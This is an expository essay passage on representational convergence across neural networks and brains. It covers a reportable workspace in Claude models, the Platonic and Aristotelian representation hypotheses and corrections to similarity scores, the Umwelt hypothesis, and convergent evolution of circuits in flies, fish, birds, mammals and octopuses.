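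Other parts of the objection are harder to answer. The final layers contain the most directly reportable representations, but Gurnee and colleagues exclude these from the workspace as "motor" representations. They concede that they drew this boundary somewhat after the fact and have no principled definition of it. Hoel also doubts that the division into early, workspace and motor layers is general. He cites someone else's analysis of several open models, which used Anthropic's code and found no sharp division into three blocks. He warns that it is early work and not an exact replication. Still, it is consistent with Nanda's finding of less distinct bands in Qwen, and Anthropic's own paper says that the transition is more gradual in some models and that sampling only some layers exaggerates its sharpness.

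These analyses suggest that a sharp division into blocks is not necessary for the abilities in question, because many of the open models can also reason in several steps. They do not show that the open models lack a shared format.

### How far the finding reaches

There is good evidence for the narrowest claim, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a small set of representations that it can report and use in many computations. The main results also hold for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but the same company made all three models. Given the partial replication in Qwen, language models in general probably have some kind of shared format, but the layers it occupies and its role in reasoning may vary.

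At the end of their paper, Gurnee and colleagues go further, writing that the architecture associated with conscious access appears to be "a solution that learning systems converge on" under the right pressures. Dehaene and Naccache say much the same, but only that this "may" be so. The claim covers every learning system under those pressures, so a detailed study of one family of models cannot establish it. Nobody has yet varied the pressures to test whether the structure appears and disappears with them. The evidence that the models and the brain share the same mechanism is also incomplete, because experimenters cannot swap one thought for another in a person and compare the effects.

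The models' training makes the cause even harder to identify. The J-space is already present before Anthropic trains a model to act as an assistant, so learning to predict text is enough to produce it. Predicting human text creates a need to combine facts and reuse results, but the text also supplies many examples of people saying what they are thinking. People often write that someone is thinking of France, but rarely write how many characters are in a line. Some of the division between what Claude can readily report and what it processes silently could therefore come from the writing it learned from. That writing cannot fully explain the division, since line lengths entered the J-space when a question required them.

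The J-lens searches for reportable contents, and each of its vectors belongs to a token, so it could never have found a shared store whose contents have no names. People can consciously imagine a face or a movement that they cannot describe. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude's workspace is verbal because Claude's outputs are words, and perhaps because most of its inputs are too. They predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual part as well. If they did, that would support the idea that a system's outputs determine the format of its workspace. It would also mean that researchers who looked only for words had missed part of the structure.

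For a more direct test, researchers could train networks without human language on tasks that differ in how much they require intermediate results. The same mathematics would work with other outputs. In a network that plays a board game, for example, researchers could use a lens to find activations that make particular moves more likely in future positions. They could then check whether networks that must plan several steps ahead store their intermediate results in a common format, and whether networks with simpler tasks lack one.

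They would also need to count the failures, as the large survey of path-integrating networks did for grid cells. There has been no comparable survey for workspaces. The most informative cases would be networks that reason well in several steps but have no shared format, and a search that starts from the successes is unlikely to find them.

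## Do different networks and brains converge on the same representations?

Researchers compare many networks with one another and with brains to learn whether a structure seen in one network also forms in others. These comparisons support broader claims than a single case can, if the systems are reasonably independent of each other.

### Curve detectors in several networks

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) brought the universality hypothesis into interpretability research, proposing that similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. They defined a feature as a property of the input that a unit, or a combination of units, responds to. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them.

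Researchers already agreed that the first layer of a network trained on photographs learns to detect edges. Olah and colleagues found that networks also share features in later layers. Four well-known vision networks all had units that respond to curves and units that respond where a finely detailed area meets a smooth one. A couple of such features also formed in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects.

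Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. Two units can respond to the same photographs but detect different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies. To establish that two networks share a circuit, researchers would have to identify the features in each and show that the weights connecting those features have the same structure in both networks. Olah and colleagues also wrote that it would be "extremely strong evidence" if researchers first noticed a feature in artificial networks and later discovered it in an animal. The grid-cell networks did not provide such evidence, because experimenters already knew about grid cells.

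Tracing weights takes a long time, so most later surveys compare patterns of activity instead. These surveys cover many more networks but reveal less about how each one works.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They claim that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on them recover something about the world that produced them.

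Their main measure is the *mutual nearest-neighbour score*. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and an input's nearest neighbours are the inputs with the most similar lists. The score is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest in the other, averaged over all inputs. Suppose k is 10 and there are 1,000 photographs. If three of a beagle photograph's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other, that photograph's score is 0.30. Two unrelated networks would average 10/999, or about 0.01.

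Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more visual tasks represented images more similarly than the weaker models did. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia articles and the language models the captions. They checked whether the pictures that a vision model represented as similar had captions that a language model also represented as similar. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its groupings matched those of the vision models.

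The scores in this second comparison were low. The highest was 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. That is still about sixteen times the chance level. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

They give three reasons to expect convergence. The first, the contravariance principle, is that the more tasks a representation must be good for, the fewer representations qualify. The second is that a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. But a larger network also has more room for unusual solutions, so this argument needs the third reason, which is that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks.

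Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence would occur in an idealised world. Consider a network that learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs chosen at random. With enough data and capacity, it gives observations a and b lists of numbers f(a) and f(b) such that

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant,

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and P(a | b) is the probability of a in the neighbourhood of b. If umbrellas appear in 2% of all moments but in 20% of those near rain, the ratio is 10 and its logarithm is about 2.3. Now suppose that each event produces exactly one picture and exactly one word. The probabilities are then the same for pictures and words, so a network that sees only pictures and a network that reads only words arrive at the same value.

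Something like this happens with colours. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from which ones tend to occur near each other in photographs, and another from language models trained on text. Both roughly matched the arrangement that people perceive.

But most text records the world less faithfully. People rarely write down obvious facts, such as that the sky is blue, and a photograph can't show somebody's belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues accept that two models can't fully converge if they receive different information. Consistent with this, longer and more detailed captions brought the language models closer to the vision models. Huh and colleagues also exclude systems built for one narrow purpose, which may do better with shortcuts. With these conditions, the hypothesis falls under the third scope of claim, which covers systems that face certain demands rather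 than every intelligent system.

### Dimensions that networks share with people

A low overall score can hide a small part that matches very well. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner looked for such a part by dividing the activity in each layer of a network into independent dimensions and giving each dimension two scores. A dimension's universality is how well the activity of other networks predicts it, taking the median over those networks. Its brain similarity is how well brain scans predict it, averaged over eight people who had all seen the same 872 photographs. An encoding model works in the opposite direction, predicting brain activity from the network.

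| Networks compared | Number of networks | Number of dimensions | Correlation between universality and brain similarity | Correlation after allowing for each dimension's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, different random starting weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Different architectures | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Different tasks | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Untrained | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

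Only a small group of dimensions scored high on both measures. In the later layers, the shared dimensions grouped pictures by content, such as people, animals, food and sport. Activity also tends to vary most along the shared dimensions. The last column controls for each dimension's variance rank, and the correlations shrink but do not disappear.

The untrained networks have the highest correlations in the table, but this doesn't show that learning is unnecessary, because a correlation measures how consistently two scores rise together, not how high they get. The dimensions that untrained networks shared reflected simple properties like broad gradients of light, and had much lower brain similarity than those shared by trained networks.

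Chen and Bonner then kept only the five or ten most universal dimensions of each trained network. The networks' match with the visual cortex, measured by representational similarity analysis, did not get worse, and on average it improved slightly. This may explain why very different vision networks get such similar brain scores. If a few common dimensions produce most of the match, other differences between the networks have little effect on the score.

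Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, extended the search to 162 models and 22,248 photographs of objects. They described each model by 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. The most consistent dimension reached 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension could find no common theme for 78% of the least-shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most-shared ones.

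The shared dimensions also predicted the activity of cells in the macaque inferior temporal cortex better than the other dimensions did. When people picked the odd one out of three objects, the shared dimensions predicted their choice correctly 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other dimensions and 33% for guessing. But the dimensions specific to one model contributed just as much to that model's overall pattern of similarities, and Mahner and colleagues describe the convergence as "far from complete".

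### Correcting the scores for size

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. This statistical error may explain the trend Huh and colleagues found. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two sources of the error.

One is width, the number of units in a layer. It particularly affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score that compares two networks' complete tables of similarities between inputs. When a layer has many units and their activity is random, every input is about equally unrelated to every other input. The tables for any two such layers therefore look much the same, and their CKA is high even if the networks have nothing in common. For two unrelated layers with d random units each and n inputs, CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, it is 0.20 for 256 units and 0.80 for 4,096.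 Activity in real networks is less random, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still favours wide networks. The nearest-neighbour score is largely unaffected, because its chance level depends only on k and the number of inputs.

The other error comes from depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 40-layer networks give 1,600, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

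Gröger and colleagues correct for both errors by shuffling the data:

1. Calculate the similarity score s for the correctly paired inputs, e.g. each picture with its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that any real relationship disappears, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers.
3. Do this many times and find the threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
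4. Report (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t.

Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.28 with a threshold of 0.10, and a pair of large models scores 0.52 with a threshold of 0.40. Both pairs have a corrected score of 0.20, although the large models look much more similar before the correction.

The team repeated the comparison of vision and language models with 204 pairs. The table gives the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's ability.

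| Score | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | All similarities between inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall shapes of the two sets of points, after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest to each other | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in neighbours survived, but the trend in overall structure mostly disappeared. The distances to those neighbours also differed between models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike in which things are close to which, but not necessarily in any other way. They call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's student. Two such networks would be like two maps that place the same villages next to each other but give the regions different shapes and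 positions.

They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that agreed on everything would also agree on neighbours. It is still considerably weaker than the result of the idealised proof, in which two networks end up with the same value for every pair of observations, near or far.

Later papers disagree about which kinds of similarity converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the scores in the table differ in two ways at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and depends only on which inputs are closer, while CKA is global and also depends on how close they are. If one network puts a cat 1 unit from a dog and 5 from a car, and another puts it 1 from the dog and 2 from the car, the order is the same but the distances differ. The paper reports that, even after correction, agreement about order increases across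 the whole set of inputs, while agreement about exact distances weakens.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction can remove the global trend when it is applied to the best match over all layers. The threshold it sets can be too strict, because the pair of layers with the highest chance score need not be the pair that really matches best. On their account, global convergence remains an open question.

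According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that vision and language models share far fewer nearest neighbours when the test set is larger. Among 1,000 assorted photographs, a beagle's nearest neighbours may simply be the other dogs, which any competent model will find. Among a million, they may be beagles in a similar pose, which a language model cannot identify from a caption such as "a dog in a garden". A score of 0.16 on about a thousand items may therefore show only that both models group things into the same broad categories.

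### Are the differences noise?

Even if researchers settled what converges, they would still have to explain why. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) propose that a system's representations depend on its ecological constraints, meaning its surroundings, senses, possible actions, goals and resources. *Umwelt* is a term from ecology for the world as a particular kind of organism perceives it. A bee's Umwelt, for example, includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the colour red. For an artificial network, the constraints include its architecture, training data and objective. On this hypothesis, how similarly two systems represent things depends on how much their constraints overlap. Bosch and colleagues therefore reject the idea that all capable systems are approaching one best representation of reality.

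This account allows for some universal representations. Sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal that something solid is in the way, so perhaps every animal that moves around represents obstacles. If so, Bosch and colleagues would attribute this to a need these animals share rather than to a general tendency towards an accurate model of the world.

Both accounts predict some agreement between systems, so the useful evidence is in how the systems differ. Under universality, as Bosch and colleagues describe it, the remaining differences are errors specific to each system. They think instead that many differences are systematic and suit each system's circumstances. In a hypothetical test, researchers would take two groups of networks that differ in one constraint, such as the pictures they learn from, and calculate nearest-neighbour scores within and between the groups. They would then repeat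 the test with much larger networks.

| Possible result | Average score within a group | Average score between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks, differences are noise | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Small networks, differences are systematic | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Large networks, systematic differences have nearly gone | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Large networks, systematic differences remain | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Bosch and colleagues cite three bodies of evidence that the differences are systematic. The first is differences between species. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor where people have three, and migratory birds can sense the earth's magnetic field. These differences are plainly not noise, but they are weak evidence against Huh and colleagues, who already accept that systems with different information need not converge. Bosch and colleagues also mention differences between species that evolved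 in overlapping environments, which are a stronger challenge to Huh and colleagues.

The second body of evidence suggests that people's representations differ even though their senses are much the same. Experience with reading, cars or Pokémon characters can apparently create new specialised brain regions, and speakers of different languages need representations for different sounds and grammar. A universalist could regard these as additions to a common core, but the core would then be only part of what a person represents.

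The third group of evidence concerns artificial networks. Many vision networks rely on texture where people rely more on shape, and networks that perform better do not always match the brain better. Bosch and colleagues also include differences between networks that started from different random weights, but this evidence is less convincing. These differences may be stable, but a representation cannot be adapted to a random start, so noise explains them at least as well as adaptation does.

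A universalist can accept that present differences are systematic and reply that they will shrink as systems gain capacity and data. The main support for this is the trend Huh and colleagues found, which could continue much further, since the language models they compared, such as BLOOM and LLaMA, are weak by current standards. Bosch and colleagues doubt this reply and argue that a bee with a larger brain and more experience would still not see the world as a person does, because its other constraints would remain. They consider it possible that one enormous model could contain every Umwelt at once, but it would need some way to select what matters to a particular creature, and only parts of it would resemble any real animal.

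It's not clear that vision models in general become more alike as they improve. Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation between how widely a model's dimensions were shared and either its size (0.08) or its accuracy at classifying photographs (−0.04). Huh and colleagues had found more agreement among better vision models, but they compared which images were closest together in each model instead of comparing dimensions, and they judged the models on a range of tasks instead of one.

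Universality also becomes untestable if every remaining difference is attributed to the systems still being too small. A testable version would predict how fast the scores should rise with scale and at what level they should stop. It would have to apply to brains, which have fixed limits on energy and space, because a law that held only for systems with almost unlimited capacity would not explain why a network resembles a human brain.

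### What the systems already have in common

The networks in these surveys are far from independent samples. Bosch and colleagues argue that they all share a human Umwelt. People took the photographs, chose the categories and designed the architectures, often with the visual system in mind. Huh and colleagues similarly worry that developers who aim for human-like performance may push their models towards human-like representations, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

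Language models have especially large overlaps in their training data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) notes that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo, which come from four organisations, all train on the same kinds of web material, including Common Crawl, Wikipedia, books and computer code. Researchers call such models "independently trained" because their designs and training procedures differ, even though their data overlap. The paper concludes that nobody yet knows how to separate the effect of shared data from the effect of a shared world.

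Comparisons between vision and language models avoid part of this problem, because pictures and text have little direct overlap. They are therefore better evidence than comparisons between two language models. However, people tend to choose the same things to photograph and to write about, so agreement between the two kinds of model could reflect either the structure of the world or human interests.

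One way to make progress is to vary the suspected causes one at a time. Mahner and colleagues did this by picking out groups of existing vision models that differed mainly in a single respect:

| What differed | Models compared | Effect on how widely their dimensions were shared |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | None that the test could detect |
| Task, with the same design and the same images | 23 | Large: highest for recognising objects and scenes, lowest for simple image processing |
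| Method of learning without labels | 10 | Possible, but not significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Size of the image collection | 12 | None that the test could detect |
| Source of images and captions from the web | 7 | Scores unusually close together |
| Type of photograph | 4 | 0.056 for faces only, about 0.10 for varied objects |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor accounts for the shared dimensions. That is fair for the collection as a whole, but the table does not show that individual factors are unimportant. The task had a strong effect in the largest comparison that held both design and images fixed. Several of the other groups were so small that a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The seven web collections are similar in that they all contain pictures people put online, whereas training on faces alone roughly halved the score.

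Another of their results fits the Umwelt account well. They examined nine models given extra training to match human judgements of similarity, and in eight of them the dimensions became more widely shared. If human-like models dominate the collection, we would expect a model that becomes more human-like to become more typical of it too. Mahner and colleagues suggest instead that both brains and networks capture the structure of the visual world. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the models and the people share a visual world. The researchers warn that their collection favours systems for tasks that people find useful.

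In language models, the architecture seems to matter more. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Training made the models less alike, so much of their similarity came from the transformer design rather than from learning. Width does not explain the drop, because training leaves it unchanged, but training can change how many dimensions a network uses, which also affects CKA. Mahner and colleagues found the opposite in vision, where untrained networks scored near the bottom of the scale.

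*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four small language models. Three of them read text in one direction, and they were more similar to each other, as measured by CKA, than to the fourth, which uses the words on both sides. The type of architecture predicted similarity better than the organisation that built the model or the data used to train it. But the nearest-neighbour score did not separate the two types, so this conclusion depends on the measure, and four models is a very small sample.

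Training methods are harder to examine because nearly all these networks learn in the same basic way, through many small adjustments that reduce an error. Shi and colleagues conclude from thousands of runs of small theoretical models that the training procedure and the objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably across runs. If so, a survey of networks that all learn by small adjustments may partly be measuring the effects of that method. Brains may well learn differently, so their resemblance to networks is better evidence about whether agreement depends on the training method than resemblance among networks is.

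*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest experiment on what makes networks resemble brains. The researchers trained versions of one vision transformer, DINOv3, from scratch, varying its size, the amount of training and the type of image. Three versions had the same design and the same number of training images, ten million, but one was trained on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. The researchers then used encoding models to predict the brain responses of people looking at ordinary pictures.

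All three factors affected the match with the brain. Training had the clearest effect, raising the average correlation for the largest model from 0.03 to 0.09. Size had a smaller effect. The smallest model reached 0.096, and a model with about fifty times as many parameters reached 0.107. The highest scores came from the largest models trained on the largest number of everyday photographs. The order of learning also resembled the brain's hierarchy. The match with early visual areas developed soon after training began, while the match with prefrontal areas took much longer.

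The effect of image type is evidence against the strongest form of universality, in which networks trained on any rich source of data converge on the same representations. But the test favoured networks trained on everyday photographs, because the people in the scanner were looking at everyday scenes, which were absent from the training data of a network trained on images of cells. A fairer test would also show people satellite and microscope images. Neither test would show what a network needs to resemble the brain of an animal with a different way of life.

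Bosch and colleagues therefore want researchers to study a much wider range of networks, including ones that learn from smells or echoes, have bodies, or must save energy, and to use brain recordings from more species. They expect to find several clusters of similar systems rather than one. If networks trained on human photographs matched people but not other animals, the representations those networks share would belong to the human cluster. If networks trained on echoes shared most of their dimensions with networks trained on photographs, and the overlap grew as the networks improved, shared human data would no longer plausibly explain the similarity.

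## Intelligence that evolved more than once

Animals offer some of the independence that artificial networks lack, because many lineages have evolved separately for hundreds of millions of years. Birds, bats and insects all fly, although their last common ancestor did not. Biologists call this convergent evolution. To infer a general principle from it, they first use ancestry to show that a trait arose more than once, then look for a pressure the lineages shared. Flying animals all have to push air downwards, which explains why they all have broad, light wings. Researchers who apply this method to brains hope to learn which circuits a task tends to produce in systems that nobody designed.

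### How to establish a separate origin

The main alternative to convergence is common descent. If the last common ancestor of bats and birds could fly, then the ancestors of crocodiles, turtles, lizards and most mammals must have lost the ability, so it is much simpler to suppose that flight evolved twice. But bats and birds did inherit their forelimbs from that ancestor, so their wings are homologous (inherited from a common ancestor) as forelimbs but convergent as wings. Whether a trait counts as convergent therefore depends on the level of description, as mechanistic identity does.

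Lineages can also use the same inherited genes to build structures that evolved separately. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes independently, yet both use versions of the gene Pax6 to develop them. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on the mouse version in parts of developing flies that don't normally form eyes, and extra fly eyes grew there. Biologists call such reuse of genes deep homology. It makes convergence weaker evidence for universal laws, since two lineages may build similar structures simply because the genes they share make those structures easy to build.

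Brains rarely fossilise, so researchers compare how they develop in living animals. *Non-thalamic origin of zebrafish sensory nuclei implies convergent evolution of visual pathways* compares the cells that relay visual signals to the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In birds and mammals, these cells belong to a region called the thalamus. The corresponding cells in zebrafish come from a different part of the embryo, so the paper concludes that the pathways evolved independently.

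### Detecting movement

A single light receptor cannot tell which way something is moving, so a circuit has to compare at least two points. Suppose that a bright spot passes over point A and reaches point B 10 milliseconds later. If the circuit delays the signal from A by 10 milliseconds, both signals arrive at the next cell together. If the spot moves the other way, the delayed signal from A arrives 20 milliseconds after the one from B. A cell that multiplies the two signals therefore responds to only one direction:

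response(t) = A(t − 10 ms) × B(t).

Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a detector of this kind in 1956, after experiments on a weevil. In 1965 Horace Barlow and William Levick, who worked on rabbits, proposed that a delayed signal instead cancels the response to movement in the wrong direction.

Borst and Helmstaedter (2015), in *Common circuit design in fly and mammalian motion vision*, compared the motion vision circuits of flies and mice and found three similarities. Both animals process increases in brightness (ON) and decreases (OFF) in separate channels. Within each channel, both compare signals that have different time courses. Both then combine the channels at the next synapse, which gives four groups of cells, one each for upward, downward, leftward and rightward motion. One plausible reason for the two channels is that firing rates cannot be negative, so a cell that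 is usually quiet can signal either increases or decreases in brightness, but not both.

The two circuits thus have the same function and, at a coarse level, the same algorithm, but the finer steps are less certain. Takemura, Nern and colleagues (2017), in *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for ‘ON’ motion detection*, note that the multiplying and cancelling models both simulate motion detection well. When they mapped the inputs to the fly's ON motion detectors, they found more complicated wiring than they would expect from either simple model. The anatomy also differs, since a mouse computes direction in the retina and a fly does so in the optic lobe, behind the eye. *Surprising similarity in fly and mouse motion vision* (Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, 2015) reports that the mouse's signals cover a small part of the visual field and travel on to higher brain regions,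 while the fly's soon reach cells that cover a large area and can steer the animal.

The last common ancestor of insects and mammals lived about 550 million years ago. The Max Planck Institute for Brain Research acknowledges that this ancestor may already have had the visual circuit that flies and mice share. If it did, the circuit evolved once rather than twice, so the age of the split does not establish convergence. Borst assumes that the circuit is the best possible one, with the fewest cells and the lowest energy use. A circuit that both lineages inherited and kept for so long is probably a good one, but they could also have kept it because it became too entangled with the rest of the visual system to replace.

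### Keeping track of direction

An animal that turns in the dark has to update its sense of direction without landmarks. In the usual model, a *ring attractor*, each cell stands for one direction. Cells for similar directions excite one another and inhibit the cells for opposite directions, so a single bump of activity sustains itself. Signals about turning push the bump around the ring. With eight cells at intervals of 45 degrees, a turn of 90 degrees moves the bump by two cells.

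In fruit flies, the ring is visible in the anatomy, because the compass neurons extend branches into a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain, where neighbouring positions stand for neighbouring directions. In *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish*, Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a vertebrate. They held the heads of 31 larval fish still, left their tails free, and recorded their brain activity through a microscope. In a typical fish, about 74 cells in the hindbrain formed a circle with a moving bump of activity. Each attempt to turn shifted the bump by a median of about 47 degrees, roughly an eighth of the circle. The bump turned the opposite way from the fish, much as a compass needle turns relative to its case. When the fish stopped swimming, the bump stayed in place for tens of seconds.

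The team also traced the shapes of 19 cells with an electron microscope. The cells' positions and branches suggest that each one inhibits the cells on the opposite side of the circle, as a ring attractor requires. These connections lie in a separate region, where the circle becomes a straight strip.

Flies and zebrafish therefore share a function and probably an algorithm, but the parts and their layout differ. In mammals, heading cells are spread over several brain regions (*Estimating orientation in natural scenes*). Petrucco and colleagues noted that nobody had worked out the wiring that gives vertebrate heading cells their properties. In the 2023 experiments, visual feedback did not affect the fish's heading signal, an apparent difference from flies, but *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* cites later evidence that the fish's heading cells do receive visual input,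 in a flexible way that resembles the fly's.

Some of the resemblance follows from geometry. Directions form a circle, so if small turns cause small changes in activity, the patterns for all directions must form a closed loop, whatever the wiring. The self-sustaining bump is a more specific similarity, but ring attractors can still differ in many details. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* (Pisokas, Heinze and Webb, 2020) simulated the circuits of fruit flies and locusts, which are homologous but differ in their connections. Both could work as ring attractors, but the fly's responded faster to turns and the locust's tolerated more noise.

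Nobody has established that insects and vertebrates evolved these circuits separately. Petrucco and colleagues suggest that similar principles may apply across the animal kingdom, but they do not discuss whether the similarity is inherited.

### The brains of birds and mammals

The evidence for separate origins is stronger for the circuits that birds and mammals use in complex cognition. Ravens plan ahead, and crows count and use tools. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Yet birds have no neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human pallium. Much of a bird's pallium consists of clusters of cells, including a large structure called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR).

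In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections of the DVR and found circuits like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them. Luis Puelles later found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium, and concluded that they had evolved separately. The circuit in dispute has three stations:

| Role | Mouse neocortex | Chick DVR |
|---|---|---|
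| Receives visual signals from the thalamus | Layer 4 | Entopallium |
| Combines signals | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium |
| Sends results to other parts of the brain | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium |

Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared how chicks, mice and geckos develop sensory circuits in the pallium. They injected embryos at different ages with a substance that dividing cells take up into their DNA, and later checked where the labelled cells had settled. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), the first neurons to form included those that receive signals from the thalamus. In the mouse, other neurons form before the ones that receive these signals, and the neurons that combine signals form last. A single stem cell in a mouse can produce every type of neuron in the circuit,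 whereas a chick needs at least two kinds of stem cell in different places.

The team also measured which genes were active in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons were very similar in chicks and mice, but most excitatory neurons, which carry signals from station to station, were not. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast, except that excitatory neurons in and around the hippocampus had also changed little. It also found that two distant regions of the chick's pallium become more alike in gene activity late in development, so similar adult cells can have different origins even within one brain.

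The argument for convergence depends on the assumption that circuits inherited from a common ancestor should still develop similarly in different species. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues support this with the cerebellum, whose neurons form in nearly the same order in several species. They accept that their methods cannot rule out an inherited circuit whose development changed while its wiring stayed the same. They consider this less likely, partly because nobody has confirmed a three-station circuit in fish or described one in amphibians. In geckos, one circuit develops in the order found in the mouse and another in the order found in the chick's DVR, which complicates the argument.

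Other biologists attribute more of the similarity to inheritance from a common ancestor. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* traces the basic connections and functions of the neocortex back to the earliest vertebrates. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, compared stretches of DNA that control when genes are active. In excitatory neurons of the bird mesopallium, these controls most resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. The experts Quanta Magazine interviewed disagreed about whether the new results favoured Karten or Puelles.

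Birds and mammals probably evolved these circuits separately, partly from inherited parts. They share many abilities and a similar wiring plan, but a wiring plan does not specify an algorithm, and it is unclear how closely their computations match. Their anatomy is also only partly alike. *Conscious birds* reports that the bird pallium has cortex-like layers and columns only in its sensory areas, so intelligence does not seem to require them throughout. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* describes four features that birds and mammals are thought to have evolved separately, including a region like the prefrontal cortex and a dense supply of dopamine to areas that combine information. It calls these features probably "hard-to-replace", but two related lineages are limited evidence for that conclusion.

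### The octopus

Octopuses are a better test of what intelligence requires, because they are as distantly related to people as flies are. They solve puzzles, unscrew jars and escape from aquariums. Their nervous system has about half a billion neurons, most of them in the arms.

Researchers know much less about how these neurons are connected. In 2023 Flavie Bidel and colleagues mapped part of the vertical lobe, which octopuses use for learning and memory. Incoming fibres spread their signals over a huge number of small cells, which pass them on to far fewer large ones. Octopuses and mammals clearly share some functions, such as learning and solving problems, but their large-scale anatomy is very different, and there is too little evidence to compare their algorithms. The claim that every intelligent animal has a global workspace, for instance, has not yet been tested by such a comparison.

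### Would evolution repeat itself?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that evolution depends heavily on accidents. He thought that if the history of life could be rerun, the result would be quite different and would almost certainly not include anything like human intelligence. His main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a deposit of fossils of strange animals that lived about half a billion years ago. Gould could see nothing about the lineages that survived that would have let an observer at the time predict their survival.

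Simon Conway Morris, who had described many of those fossils, drew the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected hundreds of convergences, from eyes to farming by ants, and argued that evolution repeatedly finds the same few workable solutions. He thought something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

A list of convergences isn't enough to estimate how strongly a pressure favours a trait, because it omits the lineages that faced the pressure and never developed the trait. Elephants are the only living animals with an elephant's trunk, and people are the only ones with human language. The two sides can also misunderstand each other when they describe traits at different levels of detail. For example, flight evolved several times, but the feathered wings of birds evolved only once.

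In a 2015 paper, the philosopher Russell Powell and Carlos Mariscal compared convergences to natural experiments and objected that advocates of convergence treat them all as equally informative. If two lineages repeat a trait because they inherited the same developmental system, the repetition may depend on an earlier accident, so it is compatible with Gould's view. A convergence is better evidence for a law when the lineages started from very different bodies and developmental systems, and when the similarity is specific enough to need explaining.

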